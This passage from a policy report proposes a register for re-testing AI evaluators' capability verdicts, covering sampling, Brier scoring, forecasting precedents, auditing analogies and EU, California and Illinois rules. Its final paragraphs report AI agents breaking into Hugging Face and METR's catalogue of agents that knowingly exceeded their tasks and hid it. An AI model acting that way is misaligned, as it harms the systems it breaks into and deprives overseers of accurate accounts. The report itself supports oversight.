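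### Re-testing old models at random

The register needs a re-testing schedule that nobody can manipulate. Every six months, its staff could select verdicts at random and have an independent team test those models again with current tools.

A simple lottery would mostly pick weak models that were never near a threshold. The staff can draw more heavily from the close calls and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the register holds 60 verdicts, of which 12 were close calls. The staff draw six of the 12 and six of the other 48. Two of the close calls fail, and none of the others does. The estimated number of failures in the whole register is

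12 × 2/6 + 48 × 0/6 = 4

or about 7% of the 60. Simply dividing two failures by twelve re-tests would give 17%. The 7% is still very rough, because six clean results among the easier cases are compatible with a failure rate there of up to 39%.

Each re-test can have two stages. The team first tests the old model with the best tools available now. If the model stays below the threshold, the team can usually stop, since older tools would seldom do better. If it reaches the threshold, the team repeats the test with tools that were public on the verdict's date. Success with the old tools means the verdict was wrong when made. If the model reaches the threshold only with the new tools, whether the verdict was wrong depends on whether it covered later tools.

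The stopping rule has exceptions. A scaffold from 2026 may be built for models that can handle long chains of tool calls, and a model from 2024 may do worse with it than with a plain prompt, as some models did with Naptime. The tools also must not call a newer model for help, or the team will be testing the newer model.

### Retired models and the cost of re-testing

Developers withdraw old models, and outsiders can then no longer test them. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need to keep access to a model after an update replaces it, because otherwise nobody can independently repeat a test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and METR could not query it for its investigation.

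A developer could agree to keep the weights of each model with a verdict for, say, two years, along with the software needed to run them. The testers could work on the developer's premises so that no copy has to leave. The developer should also save a set of old prompts and answers to help the testers confirm that they have the right model. Keeping dangerous weights longer gives thieves more time to steal them, which is a reason to limit the period.

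If a developer can't or won't supply a model that the lottery picks, the entry should stay in the sample as missing. Suppose two of ten models are missing and one of the other eight fails. The failure rate in the sample is then between 10% and 30%. If the staff replaced missing models with available ones, developers could hide their worst verdicts by deleting the weights.

Computing for hacking tests would be cheap. At AISI's average of about $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens, ten attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost about $2,000, or $12,000 if every run cost AISI's maximum of $60. Specialists would cost much more. If each re-test occupied three specialists for a month, twenty re-tests a year would require five people working full-time.

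Administration also costs money. The agency that would run California's proposed registry of AI auditors expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, and the registry would not re-test any models.

Biology verdicts are the hardest to recheck because a trial like Active Site's, which had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks, is far too expensive to repeat for every old model. Most biology entries would have to rely on written tests, with an occasional trial covering several models at once.

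### The Brier score

The standard way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and what happened. If an evaluator gives verdict *i* a probability *f*ᵢ of failing, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if it fails and 0 if it holds, the score over *N* verdicts is

*B* = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Some researchers also add the squared gap for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) uses this version, with a scale from 0 to 2, so anyone comparing scores needs to check which scale each one uses.

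Suppose an evaluator gives each of ten verdicts a 5% chance of failing, and two fail. Each failure adds 0.95² = 0.9025 and each success adds 0.05² = 0.0025, so the score is

(2 × 0.9025 + 8 × 0.0025) / 10 = 0.1825

Someone who said 20% every time would have scored

(2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16

The difference of 0.0225 is the square of the gap between 5% and 20%. It measures poor calibration, because events the evaluator called 5% likely happened 20% of the time.

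Skill requires more than calibration. An evaluator who always says 20% is perfectly calibrated here but can't tell a shaky verdict from a sound one, an ability researchers call discrimination. If the evaluator had given 50% to the two verdicts that failed and 5% to the rest, the score would have been 0.052.

The Brier score also gives evaluators a reason to be honest. An evaluator who believes that a verdict has a 20% chance of failing, but writes 5% to please a client, should expect a score of 0.1825 on that verdict. Writing 20% gives an expected score of 0.16, the lowest possible. The incentive works only if somebody eventually checks the verdict, and only if evaluators care about their scores as much as they care about pleasing their clients.

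The formula gives every verdict the same weight, so missing a serious biological capability counts the same as missing a minor hacking skill. A register should therefore publish a separate list of missed capabilities, ordered by how much harm they could have done.

### Six years of Canadian intelligence forecasts

The best precedent comes from the Middle East and Africa Division of Canada's strategic intelligence unit. From March 2005 to December 2011, its 15 analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 of these forecasts. Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both coded.

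The analysts did very well. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. Someone who always forecast the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, since events they called unlikely happened less often than they had said, and events they called likely happened more often.

Mandel and Barnes showed that a simple formula could correct most of this. It replaces a stated probability *f* with

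*t* = *f*^*a* / (*f*^*a* + (1 − *f*)^*a*)

When *a* is above 1, the correction moves probabilities towards 0 or 1. The best value for these analysts was 2.2, which turns 25% into about 8%. This value reduced the typical gap between stated and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The correction might do less well on new forecasts, because Mandel and Barnes measured the improvement on the same forecasts they used to fit it.

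Scores are comparable only between people who judged the same cases, or after an adjustment for how common the event was. If only 5% of verdicts fail, an evaluator who always gives a 5% chance of failure scores 0.0475, which beats the Canadian analysts' 0.074 without any skill. Their score is therefore not a target for AI evaluators.

The Canadian study also offers a way to handle unresolved verdicts. Its coders couldn't assign a clear outcome to about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, because the forecasts were too vague or the events too mixed. Mandel and Barnes left these out of the main analysis, then added them back with outcomes such as 0.25 or 0.5, which raised the score only to 0.090. A register could do the same. But four of the eleven claims in the seven cases are unresolved, and with such a large share, how unclear cases are scored could easily determine which evaluator looks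 best.

Intelligence agencies seldom keep scorecards like this. Mandel and Barnes list several reasons: few analysts use numbers, agencies don't routinely track what happened, and some people may fear what a scorecard would reveal. AI developers could share that fear and also worry that a competitor might advertise a better score.

### What ten verdicts can establish

Two failures in ten verdicts are only weak evidence against an evaluator who estimated a 5% failure rate. If the true rate is 5%, two or more of ten independent verdicts will fail about 9% of the time, so among twelve calibrated evaluators, at least one would probably have a record that bad. With two failures in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

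A register needs about 27 independent verdicts per evaluator to distinguish a true error rate of 20% from a claimed 5%. With that many, there is an 80% chance of flagging an overconfident evaluator and less than a 5% chance of wrongly flagging one whose claim is accurate. With ten verdicts and the same limit on false flags, the chance of flagging the overconfident evaluator is only about a third. Verdicts that depend on each other provide less evidence, so 27 entries may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

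A developer that issues formal verdicts in three areas for each of four models a year would reach 27 entries in a little over two years. Random re-tests would settle only some of these, so a useful record could take several times as long. Evaluators could speed this up by stating probabilities for each other's verdicts as well as their own, which takes little longer than reading a system card.

### Adjusting confidence, weights and safety margins

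A reader can still use a short record, as long as it changes their opinion only a little. A common method treats the reader's initial trust as a number of earlier verdicts. Suppose a reader trusts the evaluator's 5% about as much as a record of one failure in 20. Adding the two failures in ten makes 3 in 30, so the next time the evaluator says 5%, this reader would think 10%.

The Canadian formula can also correct overconfidence, with *a* below 1. But fitting it to the ten verdicts gives an *a* of about 0.47, which turns a stated 1% into 10%. The evaluator had never said 1%, so there is no evidence of how accurate a 1% forecast from them would be. Mandel and Barnes warn against this kind of correction when the set of forecasts is small, and against applying one organisation's correction to another.

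When evaluators disagree, their records can determine how much weight each gets. Suppose one evaluator said 5% for each of the ten verdicts and another said 20%. The first gave this exact pattern of two failures and eight successes a probability of 0.05² × 0.95⁸, or about 0.0017, and the second gave it 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 0.0067. If they started with equal weight, the second should now get about four times as much. If they say 5% and 20% again about a new model, the weighted estimate is about 17%.

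But if only one of the ten verdicts had failed, the record would have slightly favoured the first evaluator. A single re-test could reverse the ranking, so nobody should win or lose a contract over a record this short.

Re-tests are probably most useful for setting safety margins. If better tools raised the scores of ten old models by between 2 and 15 percentage points, a developer could require a new model to score at least 15 points below the threshold before calling it safe. If the new model resembles the old ones, the chance that later tools will raise its score by more than 15 points is 1 in 11, or about 9%. This gives the developer a usable margin even if people disagree about which of the ten verdicts failed.

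### Going-concern warnings

Company auditors have made a similar judgment for decades. If an auditor seriously doubts that a company can stay in business for about another year, it adds a going-concern warning to its report on the accounts. Researchers can then compare these warnings with later bankruptcies, which are public and fairly unambiguous.

Several different figures could be taken as the auditors' error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors examine 1,000 struggling companies and warn about 100 of them. Within a year, 20 of those 100 go bankrupt, and so do 20 of the other 900.

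| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How many warnings came before no bankruptcy? | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| How many bankruptcies came without a warning? | 20 of 40, or 50% |
| How many clean reports came before a bankruptcy? | 20 of 900, or 2.2% |

The auditors missed half the failures, but 98% of their clean reports were right. Their warnings were also useful, since a company with one was nine times as likely to fail.

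A below-threshold verdict corresponds to a clean report. A register of only these verdicts could provide the third figure but not the first two. To learn what share of dangerous models evaluators missed and how many precautions were false alarms, its staff would also have to enter and re-test models that developers treated as above a threshold.

### Stale records, easy cases and warnings that work

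Old records may be a poor guide to an evaluator's current work because AI changes so fast. An evaluator who did badly on chatbots in 2024 may have new staff and better tools by 2026. The register can give recent verdicts more weight, but this effectively makes the record smaller. If a verdict's weight halves every year, ten verdicts from three years ago together count for little more than one recent verdict. Some faults persist, though. Meta's researchers gave models too few tools and attempts in 2024, and in 2026 AISI was still finding that small token budgets led evaluators to underestimate what models could do.

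Evaluators might also protect their scores by choosing easy cases. Anyone can say 1% about a model as weak as Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite and almost always be right. Comparing evaluators only on verdicts they have all judged removes most of this advantage. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement so that companies can't pick auditors likely to favour them, and the same terms could stop auditors from turning down difficult models.

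Vague wording is harder to prevent, because it helps both the evaluator and the client. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 later forecasts expressed in words rather than numbers, and could code only 2,013 of them. A register could discourage vagueness by treating every missing probability as 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. An evaluator who expects few failures would do much better by stating a probability. But if the register is voluntary, evaluators who dislike the rule can stay out.

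The hardest problem is that a warning can prevent the event it predicts. If OpenAI treats a model as Critical and restricts it, and no attack follows, the model may have been harmless or the restrictions may have worked. A going-concern warning can likewise prevent a bankruptcy by frightening owners into putting in more money, or cause one by frightening lenders into withdrawing theirs.

A register can avoid most of this by resolving entries on capability rather than harm. A tester in a sealed environment, with refusals switched off, can find out what the model can do regardless of external safeguards. This doesn't help with forecasts about successor models. If an evaluator says the next model will probably cross a threshold and the company delays it for that reason, the forecast will look wrong. The resolution rule should state in advance that such a delay cancels the forecast.

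### What existing rules could supply

Several new rules will produce information that a register could use, though none of them creates one.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a safety and security report before they put a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the EU's AI Act. The reports cover how a company identified, analysed and reduced the most serious risks, so they should contain the reasoning behind many below-threshold verdicts. Updates to a report would be even more useful, because a company that revises its reasoning about an old model is re-checking its own verdict. Because the AI Office receives these documents,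 it is better placed than any outsider to keep a full register for Europe.

Under the code, a company must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that companies must keep track of relevant information throughout a model's life. This could preserve the details missing from Anthropic's 2025 reports, such as which version of Claude the attackers used. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that voluntary incident databases usually lack sensitive material like an agent's written reasoning. An earlier draft of the code called for a root cause analysis, but as of August 2025, the EU had not described how to do one.

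Under a new California law, a state agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and nobody may then sell a covered audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The registry will list auditors, not their verdicts. The law covers audits of the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could confirm that a developer followed its own safety policy without checking whether its model could help build a weapon.

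Two provisions would still help. Auditors must describe the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods, and a score from a register would be a much better basis than most. They must also keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, long enough for someone to re-examine an old audit. But the audit report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require the agency to publish it. The governor signed a companion law, Senate Bill 813, at the same time. Ramos, a local reporter, describes it as a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law.

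Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the auditors examine "model risks and mitigations", but DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an "audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, which is narrower. If the quoted wording governs, an Illinois audit, like a Californian one, could find a company fully compliant even if its verdicts were wrong.

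The auditor will at least see more than the public does. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that developers must give the auditor unredacted versions of what they publish. Developers must also post a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

For a register, the most useful parts of the Illinois law are its disclosure and record-keeping rules, rather than its audit rules. Developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside involvement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that these summaries must be machine-readable, so software could copy them straight into a register's evidence field. Developers must also keep unredacted information for five years, so a later checker with legal access could see what they had removed.

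METR's proposal comes closest to supplying the later checks. In July 2026, METR urged companies to log every incident in which an AI agent went seriously against its users' or developers' intentions, and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the company's own investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could last weeks or months.

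Parts of such a register already exist. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases and scores each for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it tried to hide this. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks, with the option of more, to investigate break-ins by Claude models. Both mainly examine agents' inclinations, but successful break-ins are also evidence of capability.

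Such evidence can count against a particular verdict only if the log records which model was involved. The Decoder reports that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI had judged Sol to be below Critical, so the attack belongs among the later checks in Sol's entry. How much it counts against the verdict depends on how much of the attack Sol could have carried out without the prototype.
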